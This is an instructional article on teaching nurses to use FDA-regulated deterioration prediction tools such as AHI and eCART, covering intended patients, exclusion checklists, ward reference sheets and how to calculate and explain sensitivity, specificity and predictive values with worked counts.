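# Training nurses to use AI prediction tools: intended patients, error rates and when to disregard the advice

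## What a prediction tool tells a nurse, and what it does not measure

A prediction tool is software that uses other data to estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. Its output is a score, a category or an alert. Hospitals show this output to nurses to help them find deteriorating patients sooner. It often appears on a screen near the pulse and blood pressure, although no sensor measured it. Two tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed on the market show how much these outputs can differ.

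Fifth Eye, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, makes the Analytic for Hemodynamic Instability (AHI), where "hemodynamic" refers to the pressure and flow of blood. Every two minutes, the software analyses the latest five minutes of the waveform from lead II, one of the standard views of the heart on an electrocardiogram (ECG). It then shows a green bar for "stable" or a red bar for "unstable". The FDA's decision summary, republished by Innolitics, defines "unstable" as a systolic pressure below 90 mmHg or a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg, together with a heart rate of at least 100 beats per minute. But AHI receives no blood pressure readings. It uses the variation in heart rate and the shape of the waveform, according to FDA (2021) papers on a later version.

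eCART comes from AgileMD, a company that a University of Chicago team founded. It sits inside the electronic health record and draws on nearly 100 variables, by the count of the university's Polsky Center (2024). These include vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data. A machine-learning model turns them into a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that an adult ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The FDA cleared the current version in June 2024.

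### Measurement, inference and forecast

A direct measurement is a reading of the quantity itself. For blood pressure, that means a reading from a cuff or an arterial line, a catheter in an artery that measures pressure continuously. Direct measurements can still have errors. The FDA summary of AHI mentions the known error of cuff readings in patients with low pressure, which is one reason Fifth Eye tested its software against arterial lines. But a nurse can repeat a doubtful cuff reading and get a second reading in the same units.

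AHI infers the patient's current condition. A red bar means that the last five minutes of ECG have the pattern that the software associates with low blood pressure and a fast heart rate. The bar doesn't show the pressure in mmHg, so a nurse who needs to know whether the systolic pressure is 88 or 60 has to measure it.

eCART gives a forecast, and a forecast needs a different kind of check. If AHI shows red and a prompt, reliable reading shows 125/80, the nurse has good evidence against the inference. (A reading taken ten minutes later is weaker evidence, because it concerns a later state.) A normal blood pressure does not refute an eCART score of 97 in the same way, since the predicted event may still be 20 hours off. It is a reason to look at the other vital signs, the trend and the patient.

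The later version of Fifth Eye's product has both kinds of output, AHI and a predictive indicator called AHI-PI, and both come from the same ECG lead. AHI-PI uses up to 30 minutes of AHI outputs to estimate the chance of a coming episode, meaning at least ten continuous minutes of instability. In the validation study at Michigan Medicine, an episode occurred within the next hour after 0.7% of green AHI-PI readings, 6.5% of yellow and 35.9% of red, according to the FDA papers. A nurse who has learned only that red is bad will confuse the two outputs. A red AHI bar means "signs of instability now", while a red AHI-PI indicator meant roughly a one-in-three chance of an episode within the hour, among patients ill enough to have an arterial line.

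US device rules keep these categories apart. The eCFR's *Noninvasive blood pressure measurement system* covers devices whose signal gives the pressure itself. A separate list, the eCFR's *Cardiovascular Monitoring Devices*, has one entry for an "adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator", which is eCART's class, and another for an "adjunctive hemodynamic indicator with decision point". The Federal Register's *Classification of the Adjunctive Hemodynamic Indicator with Decision Point* (2022) records that the FDA created the latter class for AHI, applicable from 1 March 2021. FDA's *Product Classification* describes such a device as detecting "current signs" of a condition. A trainer unsure which kind of output a tool gives can start with its class, though the later AHI product has codes for both indicator classes.

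### Score, threshold, time horizon and outcome

The score is the number that the tool computes. AgileMD scales the eCART score by specificity, which the table below defines exactly. Roughly, a score of 93 means that about 93% of the scores from patients who did not go on to deteriorate were lower. It is easy to misread this as a 93% chance of deterioration. In the company's prospective validation, which Innolitics also republishes, about 9 in every 100 scores of 93 or more were followed by death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The eCART display shows the observed odds next to the score, and those odds are the figure to teach nurses to read.

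The alert threshold is the lowest score at which the tool notifies staff. eCART's default settings mark 93 as moderate risk and 97 as high risk. A lower threshold flags more of the patients who will deteriorate, but also more of those who will not. Choosing a threshold therefore means weighing workload against missed cases, and a rise from 92 to 93 does not mark a distinct change in the patient's condition. AHI shows only one of two categories and no score, so its user cannot see how close a case was to the threshold.

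The time horizon is the period the output refers to, which is the last five minutes for AHI, the next hour for AHI-PI and the next 24 hours for eCART. An alert is hard to act on without a time horizon. The US rule for predictive indicators requires the maker to state a time or range of times in the labelling.

The outcome definition sets what counts as a true case, and it is the item courses most easily skip. AHI's definition requires both low blood pressure and a fast heart rate. A patient with a systolic pressure of 80 and a heart rate of 85, perhaps because a beta-blocker is holding the rate down, does not meet it. A green bar for that patient is correct under the definition, but it does not mean the patient is stable. AHI also will not detect deterioration that does not produce this combination. According to the manufacturer's manual, those patients are left to the normal course of care.

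eCART's outcome has a different gap. Transfer to intensive care is a decision by staff as well as a fact about the patient. Someone who becomes very ill and recovers with treatment on the ward counts as a non-case, even if the alert was what brought the doctor.

### What "adjunctive" means on a label

Every tool comes with an intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of the tool's purpose, patients, setting and users. The patient criteria (inclusion and exclusion) define the patients for whom the manufacturer has shown the tool's performance. AHI and eCART are both for adults only, and each has further limits.

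The word "adjunctive" in an intended use means that staff must use the output together with other vital signs and patient information, and must not base treatment on it alone. Under the AHI manual, a clinician who sees a red bar increases vigilance, reviews the patient's circulation against the other available information, looks for a cause and intervenes if appropriate. No number of consecutive red bars makes intervention mandatory. A green bar means that the clinician should maintain the normal course of care, not that the patient is fine.

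The word "adjunctive" limits what staff may do based on the tool's output alone. They may go to look at the patient because of a red bar, but starting a vasopressor for that reason alone would break the limit. Some nurses may hear "adjunctive" as "optional", which goes too far.

### Flags and true cases

Any tool that either flags or does not flag can be wrong in two ways, and a two-by-two table shows all four possible outcomes. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 results, and the condition is present in 100 of them.

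| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No flag | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is how common the condition is among the results, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The other terms come from reading down the columns or across the rows.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the tool leaves unflagged: 810 of 900, or 90%.
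- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that turn out to be true cases: 60 of 150, or 40%. Machine-learning papers call it "precision".
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged results that turn out to be non-cases: 810 of 850, or about 95%.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients already known to have or not have the condition, which the nurse does not yet know about her patient. When she sees a flag, she needs the PPV, the share of flagged patients (the top row) who have the condition. In this example, six of every ten flags are wrong even though the tool has 90% specificity. PPV also falls as the condition becomes rarer, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

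The error rates in the table depend on what each developer counted. AgileMD calculated eCART's error rates from individual scores, and its prospective validation covered 21,516,964 scores from 205,946 hospital stays, or about 104 per stay. Fifth Eye counted five-minute windows of ECG. A PPV per score is not the chance that a patient will deteriorate at some point during the stay, so a manager who reads it that way will misjudge how many patients the alerts concern.

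### The nurse's place in the chain

A nurse's charting affects the eCART score before any alert appears. Charting any vital sign on an adult ward patient starts the scoring. The software uses only data that a health professional, such as a registered nurse, has confirmed, so it excludes readings streamed from a monitor until someone confirms them. If an observation is confirmed an hour late, the score is also an hour late. A guessed respiratory rate is used in the calculation in the same way as a measured one.

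AHI needs no charting from the nurse, but someone has to place the electrodes properly and link the patient to the right monitor. The user must also click to confirm that no exclusion applies before the first output appears. The display is not always red or green. A gray bar means the ECG was too noisy or outside the range the software can handle, a black bar means data are missing, and no bar appears for the first five to seven minutes. None of these states indicates how the patient is doing.

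Someone then has to see the output. AHI makes no sound, so its red bar has no effect unless someone looks at it. On a ward, the nurse is often the first person to see an alert and nearly always the nearest to the patient. AgileMD names medical-surgical nursing staff among its end users, and the model card it supplies to the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) registry lists registered nurses first (CHAI's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*).

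No tool does the next steps. The nurse goes to the patient, takes the measurements relevant to the alert, considers what the software has no access to (the patient has just come back from the toilet, or looks grey and is not making sense) and decides whether to escalate. Escalation means calling the responsible doctor or the rapid response team, a group that attends deteriorating patients outside intensive care. Researchers on early warning systems call detecting the problem the "afferent limb" and responding to it the "efferent limb". The nurse works in both. The hospital's standard operating procedure (SOP), which sets out in writing who does what and by when in using the tool, has to connect detection to response.

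### Which tools wards use now

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 national survey of 2,203 US hospitals. Seventy percent used AI to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplies their health record. Many nurses will therefore encounter a prediction tool as a feature of the record rather than as a separate device, with no obvious moment for training.

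ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found that 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI within their health record in 2024, against 37% of independent hospitals. The overall figure was 71%, while Richwine and her colleagues report 57% for record-integrated predictive AI in 2025. The 14-point difference probably reflects a change in counting rather than a real drop, because ONC left "don't know" answers out of its denominator and the later analysis counted them as non-use. Both surveys went to hospital executives, with a request that the person who knew most about the hospital's IT answer. They show whether a hospital has predictive AI somewhere, but a trainer wants to know more than that about a particular ward.

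Many of the tools wards use are also simpler than eCART. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* (Rostam Niakan Kalhori, Haghi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 electronic warning systems in real use and found predictive algorithms, statistical or machine-learning, in only 11. Most relied on vital signs and assessment scores, like the paper charts of the 1990s on which nurses added up points by hand. The systems also differed in what they predicted and how far ahead, so a nurse who moves between hospitals cannot assume that "high risk" means the same thing in both. Among tools specific to sepsis, the review *Transforming sepsis management* lists TREWS and the Epic Sepsis Model as in clinical use and a newer system, COMPOSER-LLM, as still in an early pilot.

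### Two opposite failures

With any of these tools, a nurse can err by acting on a false flag or by taking reassurance from a missing one. According to the FDA summary for AHI, a false flag can distract staff from patients who need the attention more. If AHI shows green for an unstable patient, staff continue ordinary care, and the risk listed in the summary is failure to rescue the patient. Both errors can come from automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence or to miss what the tool does not flag.

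The opposite failure is to ignore correct advice, which even careful nurses can do. In the example above, a nurse who answers ten alerts finds nothing in six of them, and after some weeks of this responds more slowly to new ones. Alert fatigue is this decline in response after many false or useless alerts. The FDA's reviewers expected little alert fatigue with AHI because its indicator is only visual, but they based this on the design, not on evidence from a ward.

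An override is a recorded decision not to follow the tool's advice or the action that a protocol attaches to it. It can be the correct response to the first problem or an instance of the second, and the record alone often won't show which. A course that mainly teaches nurses that the tool is often wrong gives them a reason to dismiss the next true alert. If they hear mainly that it saves lives, they have a reason to stop looking at the patients it doesn't flag. A competence check (a test, simulation or observation of whether a nurse can use the tool safely) therefore needs both cases where the tool is right and cases where it is wrong.

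## Setting out who the tool is for and what it was tested on

A trainer needs to know which patients the tool is for before writing cases in which it is right or wrong. Makers of regulated tools have to state this, but the facts are spread across several documents written for other readers. So the trainer's first job is to collect those documents and put the few facts a nurse needs on one page.

### Collecting the documents

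The first document to read is the instructions for use, usually called the user manual. The FDA's AHI summary refers readers to the labelling for the complete list of warnings, precautions and contraindications, so a trainer who works only from the summary may miss some. The summary is still useful as a second document because it describes the validation study and the FDA's doubts about it. The third is the model card, if there is one, which is a short description of the model in a set format, normally written by its maker.

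US rules fix much of what the manual must contain. FDA (2022) placed AHI's type of device in class II, where "special controls" written for that type bind the maker. Under the controls in 21 CFR 870.2220, the labelling must cover:

- the sensor data and compatible sensors, and what the device measures and displays
- warnings about factors that may affect the results
- guidance on interpreting the output, including a warning that its use is adjunctive
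- the key assumptions behind the calculation
- a summary of the validation, with the patients studied and the performance, with confidence intervals, for all intended populations.

The rule for eCART's class, 21 CFR 870.2210, is similar and adds the time horizon. A trainer can check the manual against this list and ask the vendor for anything missing.

Secondhand copies of FDA documents can introduce errors. Innolitics republishes the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Analytic for Hemodynamic Instability (AHI)* below its own breakdown, which calls the validation study retrospective, although the FDA's text describes a prospective study. For eCART, Innolitics adds a column of "implicit" performance targets that it inferred from the results and that neither the FDA nor AgileMD set. A trainer who copies from the top of these pages will repeat both errors in the course.

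The documents also have to match the installed version. The FDA allowed the original AHI on the market in 2021, cleared the AHI System with its added predictive indicator that December, and cleared a further version in July 2022, as the database record from FDA shows. AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* entry, in the US register of device identifiers, still lists the product under its first name. Some makers of AI devices can also change a product under a plan that the FDA authorised in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, such plans carry labelling or notification requirements, so someone at the hospital has to receive the notices and pass them to the trainer. (The July 2022 clearance of AHI had no such plan.)

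### The 222 patients behind AHI

AHI is for health professionals managing adults in hospital who are on continuous ECG monitoring. In the FDA summary at Innolitics, the limitations follow directly after that statement. Fifth Eye has not validated AHI in patients who

- are under 18
- have had a heart transplant
- have a ventricular assist device, a pump that does part of the heart's work
- are in a sustained atrial or ventricular arrhythmia
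- depend on a pacemaker while AHI is collecting data
- are receiving comfort or palliative care, or have a do-not-attempt-resuscitation (DNAR) order.

The FDA gives two reasons for the list of exclusions but doesn't say which applies to each item. There were gaps in the data on which Fifth Eye trained the software, and some conditions may change the ECG features it analyses. A transplant, pump, arrhythmia or pacemaker can plausibly alter the signal, but a DNAR order can't, so that exclusion presumably reflects which patients were in the training data. Many patients with a DNAR order otherwise receive full treatment, and some nurses will wonder why the tool is off for them. Nobody has shown how well it works in these patients. Their observations and ordinary monitoring continue as before.

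The validation was small. It included consecutive patients admitted to critical care and emergency units at the University of Michigan between 26 November 2019 and 29 January 2020. The primary analysis covered the 222 who, after exclusions, had both a continuous ECG and an arterial line. Their median age was 61 (range 19 to 92). About 79% were White, 24 were Black, nine were Asian, and none were American Indian, Alaska Native or Pacific Islander. Specificity was 76.2% in the younger half of the group and 89.0% in the older half, a difference the summary attributes to the small sample.

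The main difficulty is the arterial line, which most monitored patients outside intensive care don't have. The FDA's reviewers were most concerned about whether the results would generalise to the full target population, since the patients studied were sicker than those the product is meant for. Fifth Eye tried to address this with blood pressures from the health record, including 60,403 five-minute windows from 751 patients outside the main study group. The FDA blacked out the results in the public summary, but its reviewers wrote that performance was consistent and gave "some assurance". That cautious wording seems fair, because the comparison relied on occasional cuff readings.

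The later indicator, AHI-PI, has the same limitation. FDA papers state that its study would ideally have covered every level of care, but that the design required patients with an arterial line. The papers report 65,969 windows but not the number of patients. A trainer on a telemetry ward, where patients wear a heart monitor but are not in intensive care, should therefore present both sets of figures as results from sicker patients elsewhere.

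### Turning exclusions into questions

A list of exclusions is hard to use on a night shift. Nurses need yes-or-no questions where "yes" always means the same thing. If "yes" means "go ahead" for one question and "stop" for the next, someone will eventually click the wrong button. In the table below, any "yes" means that AHI is not for this patient.

| Question | Who answers it | When to ask again |
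|---|---|---|
| Is the patient under 18? | Admitting nurse, from the record | On the 18th birthday, or if the date of birth proves wrong |
| Has the patient had a heart transplant? | Admitting nurse, from the history; a doctor if the history is unclear | After heart surgery |
| Does the patient have a ventricular assist device? | Bedside nurse | On return from theatre, the catheter laboratory or intensive care |
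| Is the patient in a sustained atrial or ventricular arrhythmia? | Bedside nurse, from the monitor; a doctor confirms | Every shift, and after any arrhythmia alarm or treatment |
| Does the patient depend on a pacemaker now? | Nurse finds out whether there is one; a doctor or the pacemaker team judges dependence | After a new implant, temporary pacing or reprogramming |
| Is the patient receiving comfort or palliative care? | Bedside nurse, from the orders | After every discussion of the goals of care |
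| Does the patient have a DNAR order? | Bedside nurse, from the orders | After every such discussion, and on transfer |

The questions come from the FDA's list. Each hospital will have to adapt the other two columns to its own staffing. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the nurse should not start AHI until somebody does.

Two of the questions need more work before nurses use them on a ward. The FDA summary gives no duration for "sustained", and a nurse can't apply the word without one. The hospital's cardiologists should agree a definition with Fifth Eye and print it beside the question. The other question is about pacemaker dependence. A nurse can see that a patient has a pacemaker, but some pacemakers pace only now and then, and deciding whether the patient depends on one is a specialist judgement. Asking only whether the patient has a pacemaker will exclude too many patients, but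 nurses asked to judge dependence will have to guess.

The software enforces only the first check, the confirming click on "Start AHI Monitoring". If an exclusion applies, the user clicks "Contraindicate" instead, which stops the display for that patient. Nothing in the FDA's account suggests that AHI reads resuscitation orders or surgical history automatically. Once the patient is on the system, AHI receives a change in status only if someone enters it.

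### How patients drift out of scope

A 74-year-old woman, for example, might come to a telemetry ward in normal rhythm, and her nurse might answer no to all seven questions and start AHI. If she goes into atrial fibrillation on the second day and stays in it, then agrees to a DNAR order on the fourth, each change puts her outside AHI's patient criteria, but the display may still be as green as it was on admission. Arrhythmia will probably be the most common reason that patients on a telemetry ward stop meeting the criteria, because it is one of the usual reasons for monitoring them.

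Patients can also come back into scope. If her rhythm returns to normal before she agrees to the order, AHI is suitable again and somebody has to restart it. Until then, a colleague who doesn't know why the bar is missing may think its absence means she is doing well.

eCART has a different boundary. Its indications cover ward patients aged 18 or over, with no list of heart conditions to exclude, and in CHAI's registry AgileMD cautions that the FDA has not cleared it for children, intensive care or ambulatory settings. A patient therefore leaves eCART's scope mainly by moving. The moment of transfer to intensive care is clear enough. It is much less clear whether a step-down unit counts as a ward, or what happens to an admitted patient who spends the night in the emergency department waiting for a bed. The hospital has to settle those cases with AgileMD before the course starts, because a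 nurse can't settle them during a shift.

An adult on the right ward can meet eCART's patient criteria and still have an out-of-date score, for example if nobody has confirmed her last three sets of observations.

A DNAR order takes patients out of AHI's criteria, but eCART's indications do not exclude them. eCART predicts death or transfer to intensive care. For a patient receiving comfort care, a high score may be correct but of no use to the nurse, because the family and the team already expect the death and nobody plans to transfer the patient. The hospital needs its own rule for these patients.

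Age and new devices matter most with products that cover children. In April 2026 the FDA cleared an update to the Etiometry Platform, which displays four risk indices for intensive care patients, and the indications in FDA (2026) differ for each one:

- The index for inadequate oxygen delivery is for children of 0 to 12 after surgery who weigh at least 2 kg, and for adults who are not on mechanical circulatory support.
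- The carbon dioxide index is for children of 0 to 12 on invasive ventilation.
- The acidemia index (for excess acid in the blood) has the same limits as the carbon dioxide index plus the 2 kg minimum.
- The index for hyperlactatemia, or high blood lactate, is for children of 0 to 12 after surgery, again from 2 kg.

A 15-year-old does not meet the patient criteria for any of the four outputs. A child stops meeting the criteria for the second and third as soon as the breathing tube comes out, even if the screen looks the same. An adult who goes onto a circulatory support device no longer meets the criteria for the first, and the warnings include an explicit instruction not to use that index for such patients. For a product like this, the trainer has to write separate patient criteria for each output, rather than one set for the whole screen.

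### What AHI's usability study tested

Before the FDA granted AHI's request, Fifth Eye ran a human-factors study, which tests whether intended users can operate a device without dangerous mistakes. The participants were registered nurses, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors. They worked in a simulation with AHI itself and its indications for use at hand, while specialists watched and recorded errors and difficulties. The FDA's summary, in the copy at Innolitics, lists five critical tasks:

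- interpreting the patient exclusions and changing a patient's exclusion status correctly
- linking the output to the right patient
- interpreting the output on the screen
- using the filters and understanding which patients they show and hide
- interpreting the indications for use, including that AHI must not direct therapy by itself.

The FDA reports that users completed "the vast majority" of 960 attempts at tasks and comprehension questions without error or difficulty, but it blacked out the rates and the number of participants. A similar study tested the later AHI System with 30 users. Fifth Eye described the results as positive in the summary that the FDA published.

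In a study of Fifth Eye's product, some participants were unsure which vital signs made up "signs of hemodynamic instability", even though they were professionals with the indications in front of them. Fifth Eye responded by displaying the definition prominently on the screen. A trainer should expect the same confusion on the ward and ask about the definition directly.

The usability study supports only the claim that users could understand the exclusions when asked about them and could change a patient's status when that was the task. Noticing on day four, without a prompt, that the status should change is much harder, and it isn't among the listed tasks. A hospital's own course and routines therefore have to cover it.

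### One page for the ward

The sheet should contain what a nurse needs at the screen. The table shows the contents for both tools side by side. On the ward, each tool would have its own page, with the yes/no questions printed underneath.

| | AHI | eCART |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The installed version, and whether AHI-PI is switched on | eCARTv5, with this hospital's alert thresholds |
| Output | Red or green bar for the last five minutes | Score from 0 to 100 for the next 24 hours |
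| True case | Systolic below 90 or mean below 70 mmHg, with heart rate of 100 or more | Death or transfer to intensive care |
| For | Adults in hospital on continuous ECG | Adults on a ward |
| Not for | Anyone with a "yes" to the seven questions | Children; intensive care; ambulatory care |
| Needs | A clean lead II signal from the right patient | Vital signs that a professional has confirmed |
| Tested on | 222 patients with arterial lines, one centre, 2019–2020 | 205,946 hospital stays, three health systems, 2023–2024 |
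| Error rates | Sensitivity 95.6%, specificity 84.9%, per five-minute window | Sensitivity 48.8%, specificity 93.3%, per score at a threshold of 93 |
| Never | Treat on the output alone | Treat on the output alone |
| Owner | Name, telephone number, date of next review | Name, telephone number, date of next review |

The trainer needs to explain the "tested on" line, because nurses may conclude from it that eCART's evidence is about a thousand times better than AHI's. eCART's sample is far larger, and AgileMD also ran a retrospective analysis of nearly 1.8 million stays between 2009 and 2023, but the prospective study used the same three health systems as the retrospective one, with new patients from a later period. The results therefore don't show how the score will perform in a community hospital with different patients and different habits about intensive care transfer. AgileMD (2024)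 reports good results in sepsis, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which gives some reassurance about different kinds of patients but not about different hospitals.

The page can leave out the type of algorithm and most statistics beyond the basic error rates. Those details belong in the trainer's file, with the manual and the summary. The owner's name should stay on the page even if space is short, because a sheet without an owner will eventually describe a version that the hospital no longer runs.

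### Three ready-made formats

The fullest published format is the example model card in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers. The card has sections for the device, its users and indications, performance and limitations, risks, and development data. The FDA based the order of the sections on research with users and intended it for non-technical readers. The agency does not require a card and asks manufacturers not to treat the example as a template. Chen (2026), a device consultant, still described the guidance as a draft in May 2026.

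The FDA also filled in a card for an imaginary product that screens ECGs for "Disease X", and it shows why a trainer can't copy a card straight onto the ward sheet. According to the indications, the software is for patients over 22 with recordings from compatible ECG machines. The indications don't mention patients with pacemakers, who appear much further down, as the last item in the validation study's exclusion criteria. A nurse who reads only the indications would run the software on a patient with a pacemaker, even though nobody has tested it on such patients. The trainer also has to read the study's exclusions and move them to the top of the ward sheet.

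Another weakness of real cards is that the seller writes them. In eCART's entry in the CHAI registry, the users, target population and out-of-scope settings are clear and easy to find. But the seller also claims in the entry's summary that eCART has repeatedly had the highest performance of any early warning score. The intended-use section describes validation "across all age", which must mean all adult ages, since the product is for adults only. The performance figures in the entry's summary are AUROCs, which measure how well a score ranks patients who deteriorate above those who don't. They don't show how many alerts will be false, so the trainer has to go back to the FDA summary for that.

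A team at Duke University proposed the Model Facts label in 2020, patterned on food and medicine labels. Its use is voluntary. Of the three formats, it is the closest to a ward sheet because it fits on one page and has sections for directions and for warnings about when not to use the model. A hospital without its own sheet could reasonably start from the label and add the yes/no questions.

From January 2025, ONC's certification rules for health-record software (45 CFR 170.315(b)(11)) required developers who supply predictive tools with certified software to give users "source attributes", such as the tool's intended use, out-of-scope uses to avoid, and how the developer validated it. The rules cover tools built into the record software, which may have no FDA summary. In late 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement, so a hospital should check the current text before citing it to a vendor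 and save whatever source information its record still displays.

### When the vendor does not disclose

Information is often missing even for regulated tools. The FDA removed AHI's positive and negative predictive values (PPV and NPV) from the public summary as confidential, but the special controls required Fifth Eye to supply both, as percentages and as counts. The company therefore has the figures, and a customer can ask for them. A written request works better when it names the item ("the number of red windows in the validation study, and how many were true cases") than when it asks for "more information on accuracy". The best time to send it is before the hospital signs or renews the contract.

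If the vendor still refuses, the hospital can measure some of this itself. The FDA's imaginary card describes collecting data at each site for a month before the software is used across the whole population, or testing it on the site's historical data instead. A hospital can do the same with the alerts hidden from staff. This gives local error rates, which are arguably more useful than the vendor's. It won't reveal which patients the developer left out of the training data, and a month on one ward may include only a handful of patients with, say, a ventricular assist device. The hospital should assume the tool is unvalidated for groups that small.

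When a fact is missing, the ward sheet should say "not disclosed", because a blank looks like an oversight and nurses will soon take a trainer's best guess for fact. Nurses can work safely without knowing the developer's sample size if the hospital has good figures of its own. But without an intended use or any patient criteria, they can't tell whether an alert applies to the patient in front of them, and training can't make up for that. In that case, the trainer should send the tool back to whoever approved it and ask for the alerts to stay off until the vendor supplies this information.

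## Teaching sensitivity, specificity and predictive value with the ward's own numbers

The ward sheet gives eCART's sensitivity as 48.8% and its specificity as 93.3% at the threshold of 93. A nurse also needs the prevalence to work out how many of her alerts will be false, and she needs all three figures as counts she can add up. The trainer should therefore start by counting scores before introducing the percentages.

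### Ten thousand eCART scores

In AgileMD's prospective validation, 284,678 of the 21.5 million scores were followed within 24 hours by death or transfer to intensive care, a prevalence of 1.3%. The table scales the counts in the FDA summary at Innolitics down to 10,000 scores. Its percentages come from the full counts, so the last digit may differ slightly from percentages calculated with the rounded numbers.

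| Out of 10,000 scores | Threshold 93 | Threshold 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration followed | 132 | 132 |
| – and the tool flagged it | 65 | 45 |
| – and the tool missed it | 67 | 87 |
| No deterioration followed | 9,868 | 9,868 |
| – but the tool flagged it | 662 | 269 |
| – and the tool left it unflagged | 9,206 | 9,599 |
| PPV | 65 of 727 (8.9%) | 45 of 314 (14.2%) |
| NPV | 9,206 of 9,273 (99.3%) | 9,599 of 9,686 (99.1%) |

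Nurses will learn more from filling in the table than from reading it. The trainer starts with 10,000 scores and asks how many precede deterioration (1.3%, or about 132). The tool flags 48.8% of those, about 65, and misses the other 67. It also wrongly flags 6.7% of the remaining 9,868, which is about 660. The trainer then asks how many of the 727 flags are true (65, or one in 11). Someone who took "93% specificity" to mean that 93% of flags are right can now see why most are false. The 6.7% applies to a far larger group than the 48.8%, so it produces about ten times as many flags.

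The right-hand column shows the trade-off in raising the threshold from 93 to 97. This removes 393 false flags and 20 true ones, or about 20 false flags for each true one lost. Even at 97, about six flags in seven are false.

Sensitivity also depends on the outcome being predicted. When the outcome was death alone within 24 hours, an eCART threshold of 93 flagged 71.7% of the scores recorded in the 24 hours before a death, although only 1.8% of all flags were followed by a death in that time. A nurse who hears only that eCART "misses half" may wrongly conclude that it misses half of the patients about to die.

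### Whether counts help people get it right

Percentages mislead even trained people. In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues asked 61 doctors and medical students how likely a positive result is to be true if the test has a 5% false positive rate and the disease affects one person in 1,000. The answer is about 2%. Fourteen answered correctly, and the most common answer was 95%.

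Natural frequencies are counts that all start from one group, like those in the table above. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, gave 48 doctors four diagnostic problems, some stated in probabilities and some in natural frequencies. The doctors worked out the PPV correctly in 10% of the problems stated in probabilities and 46% of those stated in natural frequencies.

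In *Health professionals' and service users' interpretation of screening test results*, Bramwell, West and Salmon (2006) randomised midwives, obstetricians, pregnant women and their companions to read a Down's syndrome screening result as percentages or as counts. Forty-three percent of the 41 obstetricians answered correctly, but none of the 42 midwives did, which should worry nurse trainers. Overall, 24% of participants answered correctly with counts and 6% with percentages, but only the obstetricians did better with counts. Many of the professionals who answered wrongly were confident in their answers.

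In a meta-analysis of 35 articles (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017), an average of about 4% of people answered correctly when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies, which are counts of people. Even with counts, about three in four got the wrong answer, so handing nurses a sheet of them won't be enough. Practice seems to help. In *Teaching Bayesian reasoning in less than two hours* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 2001), people trained to set problems out as counts improved more at once, and remembered the method better weeks later, than people trained to put probabilities into a formula.

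Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage (2013) tested 81 doctors and 81 patients and found that a visual aid improved accuracy even when people already had the numbers as natural frequencies. An icon array, a grid with one symbol per case, is easy to make for eCART. It would have 100 squares for 100 flags at the threshold of 93, with nine of them dark. None of these experiments tested ward nurses on a deterioration score, so the case for using counts and grids on a ward is an extrapolation, though both are easy to try.

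### Why a low score reassures so little

eCART's NPV of 99.3% looks like the most comforting figure on the sheet. But 98.7% of all scores precede no deterioration, so software that never flagged anyone would have an NPV of 98.7%. An unflagged score lowers the risk from 132 in 10,000 to about 73 in 10,000. The risk falls by nearly half, but it was already small, and more than half of the scores that preceded deterioration were unflagged.

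The NPV is also an average over all unflagged patients, most of whom worry nobody. Suppose that 10% of the patients who worry an experienced nurse deteriorate within a day (an invented figure). Of 1,000 such patients, 100 will deteriorate, and at eCART's error rates 51 of those will have no flag. Of the 900 who don't deteriorate, 840 will have no flag. The risk for an unflagged patient who worries the nurse is then 51 in 891, or nearly 6%, more than four times the average for all scores. This assumes that the tool's error rates are the same in these patients, which nobody has shown. Nurses should still be taught to escalate a concern as they would have without the tool, however low the score.

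Researchers make this mistake in print. *Risk factors and prediction model for post-endoscopic lithotripsy infections* describes a model for sepsis after kidney stone treatment with an NPV of 99.2%, and concludes that the model can "reliably rule out sepsis in low-risk patients". Only 32 of the 914 patients had sepsis, so predicting no sepsis for everyone would have been right 96.5% of the time. The risk was lower among patients the model did not flag, at 0.8% compared with 3.5% overall. But the model's sensitivity was 84.4%, so it missed five of the 32 septic patients, which the NPV alone does not show.

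The FDA summary for AHI calls the tool's high NPV reassuring but attributes part of it to the low prevalence of unstable windows. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) consider the NPV useful mainly for a tool meant to rule out deterioration, whereas hospitals use early warning scores to add a layer of detection.

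### AHI on two imaginary wards

AHI has a sensitivity of 95.6% and a specificity of 84.9% per five-minute window. Since the FDA blacked out the prevalence and the PPV, a trainer has to choose a prevalence to calculate a PPV from these figures. The two prevalences in the table are examples and don't come from a real ward.

| Out of 10,000 windows | 2% unstable | 20% unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 200 | 2,000 |
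| Red bar, patient unstable | 191 | 1,912 |
| Green bar, patient unstable | 9 | 88 |
| Red bar, patient stable | 1,480 | 1,208 |
| Share of red bars that are right (PPV) | 11% | 61% |

The software and its error rates are the same in both columns. On the first ward nearly nine red bars in ten are false, and on the second about four in ten are. A nurse who moves from intensive care to a telemetry ward may therefore find that a red bar she had learned to trust is now usually wrong. Romero-Brufau and colleagues give the formula, which belongs in the trainer's file:

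PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

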